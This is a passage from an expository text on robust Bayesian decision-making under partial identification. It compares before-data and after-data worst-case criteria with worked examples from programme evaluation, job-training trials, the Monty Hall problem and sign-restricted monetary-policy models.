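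For such problems, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, use a set of priors that Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed in 2021. The modeller chooses one prior for φ and accepts every conditional prior for θ given φ that puts all its probability on the identified set.

Bayes' theorem explains why the modeller treats the two parts differently. If y is the trial's result, then for any fixed φ

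π(θ | φ, y) ∝ P(y | φ, θ) π(θ | φ) = P(y | φ) π(θ | φ).

The equality holds because the trial took place in the first city, so the chance of any result depends on φ alone. The factor P(y | φ) is the same for every θ and cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1, leaving the modeller's original conditional prior. Suppose one official is sure the programme will work 3 points better in the second city than in the first, and another is sure it will work 3 points worse. If they share a prior for φ, their estimates of θ will differ by 6 points however many trials are run in the first city.

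The trial still changes what the officials believe about θ, but only by changing what they believe about φ. The effect of a poor prior for φ shrinks as the trial grows, but a larger trial does not correct a poor conditional prior for θ given φ. Macroeconomists use the same kind of set when their data cannot separate the causes of a change in the economy.

### A minimax-regret rule that discards a study

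An official who accepts every prior that respects the bounds gets the ordinary minimax-regret rule. In Lim and Park's example, two earlier studies each have a standard error of 1. The first study's effect may differ from the target effect by up to 2 and the second's by up to 1. A 2021 theorem by Yata shows that the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy if the second estimate is at least zero, regardless of the first.

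Suppose the estimates are 5 and −0.05. The rule rejects the policy. Yet the first study alone gives a 95% lower limit of about 3.04 for the effect in its own population, and subtracting the bound of 2 gives a lower limit of 1.04 for the target effect. The second estimate is practically zero and is compatible with a target effect from about −3 to 3. The target effect that best fits both studies is about 1.98.

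The rule discards the first study because of the two states in which following the second study does worst. In one, the target effect is about 1.13 and the second study's effect is 0.13. In the other, both have the opposite sign. The rule is wrong about 45% of the time in these states, for a regret of 0.51. The first study's effect could be zero in both states, because 1.13 is within the bound of 2. Under a prior that gives each state probability one half, the first study is then pure noise, and the best rule is to follow the second. The rule and this prior form a saddle point.

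After seeing the two results, someone with this prior would treat the estimate of 5 as a fluke of five standard errors and give the policy a 49.7% chance of being beneficial. Other least favourable priors exist, but Lim and Park prove that all of them assign probability 1 to the target effect being 1.13 or −1.13. Under any of them, the first study's effect cannot exceed 3.13, which is nearly two standard errors below the estimate. The same defect led the doctor to pass over a drug that had worked for 99 patients in 100.

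An official who restricts only the revisable part of the prior uses both studies. Suppose this official puts a flat prior on all pairs of study effects that differ by at most 3, as the bounds require, and lets θ be anything in the identified set. After estimates of 5 and −0.05, the lowest possible value of θ is positive with about 98% probability, so the official adopts the policy.

### When the best rule is a lottery

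With one trial, the officials' regret is θ if they reject a programme that would have helped and −θ if they adopt one that does harm. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use regret because minimising worst-case loss leads to a trivial rule here. If harm is possible whatever φ is, adopting the programme has a worse worst case than rejecting it, so the officials always reject.

Suppose first that the officials know that φ is 1, so that θ lies between −2 and 4. If they adopt the programme with probability a, the regret is 4(1 − a) when θ is 4 and 2a when θ is −2. The worst-case regret is smallest at a = 2/3, where both are 1.33, compared with 2 for adopting outright and 4 for rejecting outright. The officials can do this by offering the programme to a random two thirds of eligible people.

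Now suppose that they do not know φ. To keep the problem solvable, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use a prior that gives probability one half to each of two opposite values, here 1 and −1. Let A be the probability that a rule leads to adoption when φ is 1, and B the probability when φ is −1, where θ lies between −4 and 2. The largest Bayes regret over the set of priors is

½ max{4(1 − A), 2A} + ½ max{2(1 − B), 4B}.

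The maximum expected regret over Γ is smallest, again 1.33, when officials adopt the programme with probability A = 2/3 if φ is 1 and B = 1/3 if φ is −1. Whether a rule can reach these probabilities depends on the trial's precision. An official who adopts the programme whenever the estimate is positive guesses the sign of φ correctly with probability Φ(1/σ), where σ is the standard error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is above 2.32, this probability is less than 2/3, and following the sign of the estimate is the only Γ-minimax regret rule. If σ is below 2.32, following the sign means adopting the programme too often when φ is 1 and too rarely when φ is −1, so the officials should randomise.

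For a general bound k and possible study effects of m and −m, with m less than k, the officials randomise when Φ(m/σ) exceeds (m + k)/(2k). A large enough trial makes a lottery necessary, because once the officials know enough about φ, the remaining risk comes from the part of θ that no trial in the first city can measure. In the example, a standard error of 2.32 already gives the same guaranteed value as perfect knowledge of φ.

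Many rules reach this value. With a standard error of 1, the officials can adopt the programme with probability 74% after a positive estimate and 26% after a negative one, or they can increase the probability linearly from 0 at an estimate of −2.97 to 1 at 2.97. Many rules tie because the least favourable prior makes θ zero on average for each value of φ. When φ is 1, for example, it gives probability 1/3 to θ = 4 and 2/3 to θ = −2. Every rule is therefore a Bayes rule for this prior, and the only restriction on the choice is that no other accepted prior can be worse for the rule.

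The tied rules perform very differently if the two-point prior is wrong. If the true study effect is 10, the programme certainly helps the second city. The rule with two steps still rejects it 26% of the time, with a regret of up to 3.3, while the linear rule almost always adopts it. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that when the prior's two points are close to zero, the linear rule is practically the same as a minimax-regret rule for the problem where all priors are allowed. An official who chooses the linear rule therefore gives up little if the prior for φ is wrong.

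With several studies, the officials can sometimes do without a lottery. Some combinations of the estimates have the same distribution whichever of the two points φ is at, so they can supply the randomness instead. A rule that gives weight to such a combination can reach the required probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

### Taking the worst case after the data

If the officials instead use the after-data criterion, which takes the worst case over the updated priors, they adopt the programme with probability 2/3 after any positive estimate and 1/3 after any negative one, however large the estimate or precise the trial. This table compares the two lotteries with a rule that follows the sign of the estimate, for a standard error of 1. The last column takes the worst case separately after each estimate and averages the results.

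| Rule | Chance of adoption after a positive estimate | After a negative estimate | Worst-case regret before the data | Average of the worst cases after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 100% | 0% | 1.68 | 2.32 |
| Best before the data | 74% | 26% | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| Best after the data | 67% | 33% | 1.54 | 1.54 |

The columns differ because the second one lets the worst-case θ change with the estimate. Suppose φ is 1 and the officials follow the sign of the estimate. After a positive estimate they adopt the programme, and the worst case is θ = −2, with a regret of 2. After a negative estimate they reject it, and the worst case is θ = 4, with a regret of 4. Positive estimates occur 84% of the time and negative ones 16%, so the after-data average is 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 4 = 2.32. But the effect in the second city does not depend on which people the trial recruited in the first.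 Before the data, the officials must choose one value of θ for φ = 1, and the worst is −2, with an average regret of 0.84 × 2 = 1.68.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues describe the difference as a matter of timing in a game against Nature, which chooses a prior before seeing the estimate in the before-data game and after seeing it in the after-data game. The researchers prove that if the officials may use lotteries, the two criteria agree only when the sign of φ determines the sign of θ, which here would require k to be at most 1.

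Without lotteries, the criteria agree more closely. The after-data criterion always follows the sign of the estimate, and the before-data criterion does the same if σ is at least 2.32. At σ = 1, however, the officials can lower their worst-case regret from 1.68 to 1.61 by adopting only when the estimate exceeds 0.57. A threshold of −0.57 does equally well because the problem treats adoption and rejection symmetrically.

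### A rule for fourteen job-training trials

A two-point prior is too crude for real studies. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, developed an after-data rule that works with any number of studies and an ordinary prior for their effects. It has two steps:

1. For each possible set of study effects, find the lower and upper ends of the identified set for θ. The worst-case regret of rejecting is the upper end, or zero if that end is negative. The worst-case regret of adopting is minus the lower end, or zero if that end is positive.
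2. Average both regrets over the updated distribution of the study effects, and choose the option with the lower average.

When the identified set includes both signs, the rule amounts to adopting the policy if the midpoint of the set is positive on average.

Christensen and colleagues applied this rule to 14 randomised trials of job-training programmes from several countries, and asked whether Germany should have offered such a programme to unemployed young men and young women in 2010. Each trial differs from the German case in the participants' age and sex, and in the country's OECD membership, economic growth and unemployment. The rule multiplies this difference by a constant to get the trial's bound, and θ must satisfy all 14 bounds. Ishihara and Kitagawa had earlier used a constant of 0.025. No θ satisfied every bound with that value, so Christensen and colleagues raised it to 0.25.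 The officials cannot learn from the data where in the identified set θ lies, but several studies together can show that the bounds are too tight.

For young women, the rule and the simpler plug-in method, which treats the estimates as if they were the true study effects, both recommend the programme. For young men, the rule adopts the programme and the plug-in method rejects it. The lower end of the identified set is the largest of the 14 lower bounds, and for young men two trials nearly tie for it, one in the United States at −0.319 and one in Brazil at −0.330. The standard errors average 0.034. Because the lower end can rise if either true effect is higher than its estimate, it is on average higher than the larger of the two estimates. With a standard error of 0.034 for both trials, the average is about −0.305, which is enough of a shift to reverse the decision.

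Christensen and colleagues prove that the averaging rule has the lowest average worst-case regret in large samples, and that under mild conditions any rule that behaves differently does strictly worse. The influence of the prior for the study effects vanishes as the samples grow, but it may still matter with 14 imprecise trials. Their application assumes a flat prior for each study effect. A prior that pulled the effects towards one another, like the one that moved the batting averages towards the group mean, would shift the two bounds that nearly tie, and the case for young men is close enough that this might change the answer.

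Christensen and colleagues also argue that their rule is Γ-minimax in the before-data sense. Their argument moves the maximum over priors inside the average over possible data sets, which is valid only if the worst-case prior may differ between data sets. In the two-point example, their rule follows the sign of the estimate, but a threshold of 0.57 has a lower worst case before the data are seen.

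### A restriction that the after-data criterion breaks

In the city example, the after-data criterion allows strange combinations of θ and the estimate, but every distribution of θ that it implies was already in the officials' set. A natural further restriction removes this property. Lim gives an example in which φ is −2 or 2 with equal probability and θ is within 1 of φ. A test gives the correct sign of φ with probability p. The officials also believe that the target effect is zero on average, which here means that the trial neither overstates nor understates it on average.

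Let t be the average of θ when φ is 2, so that t lies between 1 and 3. The restriction then forces θ to average −t when φ is −2. Consider the rule "always adopt", with −θ as the loss. Before the data its expected loss is 0 under every accepted prior, because θ averages zero. These are the after-data figures for p = 0.8:

| Test result | Chance that φ is 2 | Average θ if t = 1 | Average θ if t = 3 | Worst-case loss from adopting |
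|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Bad | 20% | −0.6 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

The two test results are equally likely, so the average worst-case loss after seeing the data is (1.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.6. For a general p, the worst-case loss is 3(2p − 1) after a bad result and −(2p − 1) after a good one, which average to 2p − 1. A more accurate test therefore raises the policy's average worst-case loss, even though the officials would adopt the policy after either result.

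The problem comes from using t = 3 after a bad result and t = 1 after a good one. Averaged over the two results, these choices imply that θ is 1.4 when φ is 2 and −2.6 when φ is −2, for an overall average of −0.6. The officials had explicitly ruled out such a prior. If they had to choose between always adopting and always rejecting, and adopting also brought a guaranteed gain of 0.1, they would adopt before the data. If they instead judged always adopting by its average worst-case loss after the data, that loss would be 0.5, and they would reject.

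The conflict does not affect every decision. If the officials may follow the test, the best plan under both criteria is to adopt the policy after a good result and reject it after a bad one, with a guaranteed gain of 0.3. The conflict arises when the officials compare plans that do not depend on the test, or ask what the test is worth.

### Lim's theorem

Lim's theorem identifies the sets for which this cannot happen. It assumes that the possible values of θ form a closed and bounded set, that the set of priors is closed and convex, and that every accepted prior predicts the same distribution of data. For each possible data set, we can choose any member of the updated set of priors, then average the choices using the probabilities of the data. If the set of all such averages equals the original set of priors, the original set has the property Lim calls Aumann plausibility. With a single prior,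 this is the familiar fact that updated beliefs average to the prior.

The theorem states that Aumann plausibility holds exactly when the modeller could have built the set piece by piece, as follows:

- one prior for the quantity the data can reveal;
- for each value of that quantity, a separate set of conditional priors on its identified set;
- every combination of conditional priors from those separate sets.

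One direction follows from the earlier use of Bayes' theorem, because updating changes only the weights on the pieces, and the new weights average out to the original ones. In the other direction, if a restriction links the pieces, the after-data criterion can combine parts of different accepted priors into one the modeller does not accept. In Lim's example, the modeller accepts a prior that splits its probability equally between −3 and 3, and another that splits it equally between −1 and 1. Joining the lower half of the first to the upper half of the second gives a prior on −3 and 1, which averages −1 instead of 0.

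If the officials stop requiring an average of zero, always adopting has a worst-case loss of 1 before they see the data. After they see the data, the average worst-case loss is also 1, whatever the test's accuracy. Lim also proves that, for sets of priors built in this way, a more informative experiment is never worth less under the after-data criterion, which extends David Blackwell's theorem for single priors.

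A set passes the test if it contains every conditional prior for θ given φ that lies within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of a preferred one, with the limit applied separately for each φ. A set that limits the divergence of the joint prior instead fails, because it also lets the prior for φ vary. An ε-contamination set passes if the contamination affects only the conditional priors. Officials who want to keep a belief in unbiased trials can require the mean of θ given φ to equal φ for each φ, but the expected target effect given φ is then φ under every prior in the set, so the ambiguity about θ no longer affects the decision.

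Lim concludes that people should use the after-data criterion only with sets that pass. For those sets, Lim considers its extra caution legitimate because no data could contradict the link it allows between θ and the trial's random error. Officials can still object that they need no data to reject the link, because they know that chance in recruiting people for a trial in one city does not alter how a programme works in another. The city example also satisfies the theorem's condition, yet the two criteria lead to different lotteries there.

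### Observations that are better ignored

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) describes a sharper conflict. An agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, and must predict its value, losing 1 for a wrong prediction. The agent will first observe X, which is also 0 or 1, but knows nothing about how X relates to Y. For example, X could be the verdict of a consultant who might be always right, always wrong or no help at all.

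Before the observation, the best rule is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every accepted distribution. After the agent sees X, whether it is 0 or 1, the chance that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the after-data criterion, the agent therefore tosses a coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. The agent knows in advance that it will happen, and would accept up to 1/6 of extra expected loss to avoid hearing the consultant.

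Grünwald and Halpern give a sufficient condition for ignoring an observation X to be optimal, judged before the data are seen. For every accepted distribution of Y, the set also contains a distribution that gives Y the same probabilities and makes X and Y independent. Under independence, using X only randomizes the choice of action, so no rule can guarantee more than the best rule that ignores X. The condition does not hold in the city example, since the officials are sure that the trial measures φ.

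Like Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, they treat the two criteria as solutions to two games. A bookie chooses the distribution before the observation in one game and after it in the other. Each criterion gives an equilibrium strategy for its own game, so they don't consider the agent inconsistent, but they think it has to decide which game it is playing. In the second game the bookie also learns X, and may be able to use it better than the agent can.

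They also give a condition under which the games have a common solution, meaning a rule that is optimal both before and after the observation. The condition holds if the set contains every combination of an accepted distribution for X with an accepted updated distribution for Y at each value of X. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced this condition in 2003 under the name rectangularity and showed that it makes worst-case choice consistent over time. The bookie gains nothing by waiting for the observation, because the set already contains a distribution that suits each observation separately.

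Rectangularity is a demanding condition for statisticians. Lim notes, using a 2018 result by Ellis, that if every data set is possible in every state, a modeller who combines a known statistical model with more than one prior can never satisfy it. The known model fixes the distribution of the data in each state, while rectangularity requires that beliefs about the state can vary separately for each data set. The after-data criterion is equivalent to enlarging the set until it is rectangular. This may leave particular decisions unchanged, as it did for the walker, but with more than one prior that is not guaranteed for every decision.

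### The case for each criterion

The Monty Hall problem shows what the before-data criterion can achieve. A car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides a goat. The contestant does not know which door the host prefers to open when doors 2 and 3 both hide goats. A contestant who always switches wins with probability 2/3 whatever the host's preference. But after the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 2 could be anything from 1/2 to 1. In the worst case it is 1/2, so under the after-data criterion switching is only as good as tossing a coin to choose between the two closed doors. In the 2008 conference version of their paper, Grünwald and Halpern use this problem to defend both sets of priors and worst-case choice. The set has natural sharp boundaries, and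 the worst-case rule gives the solution most people accept.

The before-data criterion leaves the modeller's set and statistical model unchanged. Under this criterion, having data never makes anyone worse off, because ignoring the data is always one of the available rules. Its guarantee also suits a body that makes many similar decisions, like the factory with thousands of machines.

As in the drug trial, a plan chosen before the data arrive may look wrong afterwards, and a decision maker who is free to change course may abandon it. Such a plan is also harder to compute, because it must specify an action for every possible result. Once the data are in, the officials need to find only one action, which makes the rule of Christensen and colleagues practical for 14 trials.

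Calibration does not settle whether to update on the observation. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Grünwald and Halpern extend this to sets of probabilities and ask for the narrowest updated sets that still contain the true frequencies. Every method that achieves this for all sets of priors sorts the possible observations into groups and updates only on the group. The grouping may put every observation in a single group, which amounts to ignoring the data. Peter Walley gave a stronger argument for updating on the observation itself. If one rule counts as better than another only when its expected loss is no higher under every accepted distribution, then updating is the only right method. But that criterion leaves many pairs of rules unranked, so the officials cannot use it to choose a city programme when the accepted priors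 disagree.

Lim and Park propose a way to plan consistently without a full set of priors. The decision maker states a probability distribution for the data and the set of beliefs they expect to hold after each possible result. They then find the worst-case expected loss after each result and choose the plan that makes the average of these losses smallest. This could suit a development economist who cannot put a prior on every way a cash transfer could affect households, but who may know from experience what results such studies tend to produce. The plan is consistent because it minimises the same quantity before and after the data. This does not make the beliefs held after the data reasonable. For example, someone who expects to toss a coin after hearing the consultant can plan consistently for that and still be wrong half the time, when ignoring the consultant would have limited the error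 rate to a third.

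## Monetary policy and the size of the set

The officials in the second city could not learn from the trial how the two cities differed. A central bank has a similar difficulty with its own country's data. It tends to raise interest rates when the economy is strong, so rates and output can rise together even if higher rates reduce output. More years of data make the estimate of this pattern more precise but do not separate the bank's reactions from the effects of its decisions. Economists have tried sets of priors of several sizes on this problem.

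### What the data leave open

Their usual tool is a vector autoregression, which forecasts several economic variables from the past values of all of them:

y_t = b + B₁y_{t−1} + … + B_p y_{t−p} + u_t.

Here y_t lists the variables in period t and u_t lists the forecast errors. A structural vector autoregression adds the equation A₀u_t = ε_t, which explains the errors in terms of uncorrelated shocks ε_t, each with variance 1. One of these is the policy shock, the part of an interest-rate change that is not the central bank's usual reaction to the economy.

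With six variables, the data determine 21 variances and covariances of the errors, but A₀ has 36 entries. Many versions of A₀ therefore fit equally well, and any two differ by a rotation. Economists narrow the choice with sign restrictions, such as requiring that the central bank not cut rates in response to higher output.

A model with two variables shows what these restrictions achieve. Suppose the forecast errors of the interest rate r and output y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The bank follows the rule r = βy + policy shock, where β is at least 0 and a positive policy shock does not lower the rate. If we divide r − βy by its standard deviation, we get a policy shock with variance 1, and each variable's response to it is their covariance. The response of output is

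θ = (0.6 − β) / √(1 − 1.2β + β²),

and the response of the rate is (1 − 0.6β) divided by the same square root. The rate's response is negative if β exceeds 5/3, so β lies between 0 and 5/3. If the bank ignores output (β = 0), the correlation must come from the effect of rates, and a policy shock raises output by 0.6. If β is 0.6, the shock has no effect on output. At β = 5/3, it lowers output by 0.8. All these versions fit the data equally well, so the identified set for θ runs from −0.8 to 0.6.

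Using a single prior selects one answer from this range, and a modeller can easily do this by accident. A flat prior over θ gives an average effect of −0.1 and a 57% chance that output falls, while a flat prior over β gives −0.2 and 64%. Both priors express ignorance, and no amount of data would make their answers agree.

### Every prior that respects the restrictions

The largest set is Giacomini and Kitagawa's, which the officials in the second city used. Here φ stands for the coefficients and the covariances of the errors. If the identified set for θ runs from ℓ(φ) to u(φ), the average of θ after updating can be anything from

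E[ℓ(φ)] to E[u(φ)],

where both expectations use the updated distribution of φ. The formula holds because an accepted prior may put all its probability on the lower end for every φ, or on the upper end for every φ. In the example, ℓ is −√(1 − c²) and u is c, where c is the correlation between the errors. To compute the range, the researcher draws many values of φ, finds both ends for each and averages them. The lowest probability that any accepted prior gives to "output falls" is the share of draws in which the whole identified set is below zero.

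Giacomini and colleagues explain in their review that the range of averages converges to the true identified set as the sample grows, provided the updated distribution of φ becomes normal around the truth and the identified set is an interval whose ends vary smoothly with φ. The researcher can also report a robust credible region, the shortest interval with at least a 95% probability under every accepted prior. In large samples it covers the true identified set at least 95% of the time. With a single prior, the usual 95% interval ends up strictly inside the identified set, so it omits values the data can never rule out.

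The drawback is a wide range that depends on odd priors. Its ends come from priors that put all their probability on the most extreme possible value of θ, whatever φ turns out to be.

### Priors near a favoured one

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, look for something between one prior and all of them. The researcher names a favoured conditional prior π* for θ given φ and accepts every π whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most a radius λ:

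∫ ln(dπ/dπ*) dπ ≤ λ, separately for each φ.

They keep a single prior for φ. If that prior varied too, the set could include priors that fit the data badly, and a wide range of answers might reflect those priors instead of what the data cannot determine.

The radius has no natural unit, but a special case shows its scale. If someone discards part of the favoured prior and rescales the rest to sum to 1, the divergence is ln(1/k), where k is the probability the favoured prior gave to the part kept. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows discarding outcomes whose total probability under that prior is at most 9.5%. The limit is 63% at a radius of 1 and 99.995% at a radius of 10.

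To find the largest average of θ, the researcher multiplies the favoured density by e^{sθ}, rescales it and raises s from zero until the divergence reaches λ. This shifts probability smoothly towards high values. Lowering s below zero until the divergence reaches λ gives the smallest average. With a flat favoured prior from −0.8 to 0.6, the average effect stays between −0.28 and 0.08 when λ is 0.1, and between −0.61 and 0.41 when λ is 1.

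Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig suggest choosing λ by working backwards from a range of averages. In the example, a researcher who finds only average effects from −0.45 to 0.25 reasonable, and every one of them reasonable, should set λ at about 0.41. The worst-case expected loss is the same whether the neighbourhood surrounds the prior for everything the data leave open or only the prior for the quantity of interest, so the researcher can set λ using whichever quantity is most familiar. In a model of the US labour market, for instance, earlier studies put the response of labour supply to wages between about 0.1 and 2.2. They support that range much better than they support any particular bell curve over it.

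As λ grows, the shape of the favoured prior matters less, until only its support matters. If the support fills the identified set, the range of averages approaches the range across all priors. The best estimate under squared error then approaches the midpoint of the identified set in large samples, which is −0.1 in the example. A modeller who starts with the flat prior over β, which gives −0.2, also ends at −0.1.

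### Averaging a definite model with an open one

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella give some weight to a model with a single prior and the rest to a model that accepts every prior within the restrictions. This is an ε-contamination set in which the second model supplies the contamination. If the definite model has weight w after the data and an average effect of m, the range runs from

w·m + (1 − w)·E[ℓ(φ)] to w·m + (1 − w)·E[u(φ)].

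Suppose a theory of the economy implies an effect of −0.4 in the example. With half the weight on that theory, the range is −0.6 to 0.1. The researcher can also calculate how much weight would make the whole range negative, which here is anything above 60%.

| Set of priors in the two-variable example | Range of the average effect |
|---|---|
| Flat prior over θ alone | −0.10 |
| Radius 0.1 around the flat prior | −0.28 to 0.08 |
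| Radius 1 | −0.61 to 0.41 |
| Half the weight on a theory with −0.4 | −0.60 to 0.10 |
| Radius 10 | −0.80 to 0.60 |
| Every prior within the restrictions | −0.80 to 0.60 |

The two smaller sets represent different doubts. When the probability is split evenly between models, a prior can put half of it on a single extreme value. A neighbourhood of a smooth prior excludes such a prior at any radius, because the divergence between the two priors is infinite.

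The data change the weights only if the two models differ in what they imply about φ. If both models allow the same values of φ and use the same prior for it, they predict the data equally well, and the weights stay at the values the researcher chose.

### US data from 1965 to 2007

Giacomini and colleagues apply all three approaches to monthly US data from a 2019 study by Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez. The variables are real output, the price level, commodity prices, two measures of bank reserves and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank steers. The restrictions mostly concern the central bank's behaviour. Within the same month, the funds rate does not react to reserves or fall in response to higher output or prices. A tightening shock does not lower the funds rate in its first month.

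With a uniform prior over the admissible rotations, the funds rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points after a typical tightening shock and returns to its earlier level after about six months. Output is about 0.2% lower over the following year. The chance that output falls is about 85%, both in the first month and a year later. These are the results for the larger sets:

| Set of priors | Average response of output | Lowest chance that output falls |
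|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.1 | Negative at every horizon | Not given |
| Radius 1 | Negative only at some horizons under a year | Not given |
| Radius 10 | Range includes zero at every horizon | Not given |
| Half the weight on a definite model | Negative at horizons under a year | 50% after a year |
| Every prior within the restrictions | Range includes zero at every horizon | Close to 0 at every horizon |

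The definite model in the fourth row assumes that output, the price level and commodity prices do not respond to a policy shock within the month, and that the funds rate does not respond within the month to shocks to the two measures of reserves. Together these assumptions determine the effect of a policy shock. Output cannot respond in the first month in this model, so the average response in that month can still be zero or positive. The two models have the same implications for φ, so their weights stay equal. The 50% in the last column mostly reflects the definite model's weight, because output almost certainly falls in that model and an accepted prior can make a fall almost impossible in the other. The definite model would need a weight of at least 55% to make the average response after a year clearly negative.

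On average across horizons, the 95% interval for output under the single prior is 40% as wide as the robust region that allows every prior, so much of the apparent precision comes from the uniform prior over rotations. The finding that a tightening reduces output holds for someone who doubts that prior a little (a radius of 0.1), but mostly does not hold at a radius of 1.

These restrictions and data alone cannot establish that higher rates reduce output, but the results do not suggest that higher rates fail to do so. A researcher with other reasons to expect a fall in output can build them into the favoured prior or the definite model. The two smaller sets give more precise results, but neither keeps the large-sample guarantee, so their intervals can miss parts of the true identified set however much data arrive.

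### Choosing a path for the interest rate

A central bank has to choose a rate even if the range of effects includes zero. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, treat the choice as a statistical decision. The action a is a path for the interest rate over several quarters, and the loss adds up squared deviations of the economy from its targets. It takes the form

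L = c + a′Ha + 2a′g,

where H and g depend on how strongly the economy responds to the rate. The constant c collects what no path can change, such as the variance of future shocks.

Their robust rule uses the after-data criterion. Like the rule for the fourteen job-training trials, it averages the worst case for each φ over the updated distribution of φ, but it uses loss instead of regret. A second version replaces the loss with the regret,

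(a − a*)′H(a − a*),

where a* is the best path for someone who knew the true effects. The two versions can disagree because c influences which effects count as worst under the loss version but drops out of the regret.

Suppose inflation is heading for 2 points above target, and each point added to the interest rate lowers it by D points, where D is either 0.5 or 1. If the rate rises by a points, the loss is (2 − Da)² plus an unavoidable part, which is 0 if D = 0.5 and 5 if D = 1. The loss is at least 5 if D = 1 and, for any sensible a, at most 4 if D = 0.5, so the worst case is D = 1. The loss rule therefore raises the rate by 2 points, the best choice for that case. If D is really 0.5, inflation stays a point above target. The regret rule ignores the unavoidable part and raises the rate by 2.67 points, which leaves inflation 0.67 points from target whether D is 0.5 or 1.

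The unavoidable part does vary in this way in Kitagawa and Martinalli's model. To keep the rate on a planned path, the bank has to cancel its usual reactions to other shocks. It does this with policy surprises, which disturb output and inflation more when policy has a stronger effect.

They apply the rules to a policymaker who, at the start of 2006, chooses a path for the federal funds rate over eight quarters. The targets are output at its normal level (a closed output gap) and 2% inflation. The model uses quarterly data up to the end of 2005. By assumption, a tightening shock raises the rate and lowers the output gap and inflation for the first four quarters. It must also account for at least half of the variance of the rate's forecast errors in the quarter when it occurs.

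Without the variance requirement, the worst-case loss can be unlimited. The two-variable example has the same problem. When β is close to 5/3, a policy shock barely moves the rate but lowers output by almost 0.8, so the implied fall in output from a one-point rise in the rate is very large. Requiring the shock to account for half of the rate's variance keeps β below about 0.71, so a one-point rise lowers output by at most 0.2.

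Both robust rules raise the rate at first, then ease, and raise it again towards the end. Kitagawa and Martinalli compare them with rules that take the same worst cases but treat the estimates of φ as exact. In the first year, the robust loss rule sets rates 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower than its counterpart, and the robust regret rule 1.3 to 2.1 points lower. The average worst-case regret is 26.5 for the robust regret rule, 49.5 for the rule that treats the estimates as exact, and 48.9 for the path the central bank followed. The robust regret rule is designed to minimise this quantity, so the figures measure the gain within the model and cannot show that following the rule would have worked better in practice. Under the loss criterion the gain is small, 101.0 against 103.8.

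The model also assumes that the public is surprised every quarter by a bank that keeps departing from its usual behaviour. Kitagawa and Martinalli doubt that the surprise would last if the departures were large. In their main application, which uses a historical record of policy decisions to determine the effect, treating the estimates as exact gives a rate of 15.2% in the second quarter, compared with an actual rate of 3.98% at the end of 2005.

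### Is the radius as arbitrary as a prior?

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig concede that the scale of the radius λ is hard to interpret, so they derive it from a range of averages. Choosing the ends of that range also takes judgement, and a critic can say that a researcher who could not justify a prior has no better justification for a radius. But the judgement is about a familiar quantity, like the walker's one to three rainy days in ten, and it requires less than specifying a complete prior.

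The harder problem is that the same radius means different things around different priors. In the two-variable example, the average effect is negative under every accepted prior only up to a radius of 0.031 with a flat prior over θ, but up to 0.095 with a flat prior over β. Reporting only the radius therefore does not show how cautious the analysis is. Also, no prior in the neighbourhood puts weight on values that the favoured prior rules out. If the favoured prior puts all its weight on one value of θ for each φ, every radius gives the same answer and the method offers no protection.

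Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig prefer to fix the radius of the set rather than a penalty for distance from the favoured prior, because a set of priors should describe what someone believes. Fixing the penalty simplifies the computation, but the implied radius then depends on the loss function, so two people with the same beliefs would have different sets of priors if they cared about different mistakes.

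For a researcher reporting evidence, a better reply is to give results for several sizes. Giacomini and colleagues show results for radii of 0.1, 1 and 10, and report the 55% weight at which the conclusion about output becomes clear. Readers can then compare these figures with their own doubts. They can't do this with results from a single prior, which don't show how much they depend on that prior.

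A central bank can publish only one interest rate, so it has to settle on one set of priors. If it accepts every prior within the restrictions, it no longer has to choose a radius, but it may have to choose other numbers instead. In the 2006 application, one such number is the share of the rate's variance that the policy shock must explain, which is set at half. Under the loss criterion, the worst case lay exactly at this limit in 98% of the draws of φ, so a different threshold would probably have changed the recommended path. Under the regret criterion, the worst case lay away from the limits of the identified set in 75% of the draws. The regret rule therefore depends less on a threshold that the policymaker would find hard to defend.
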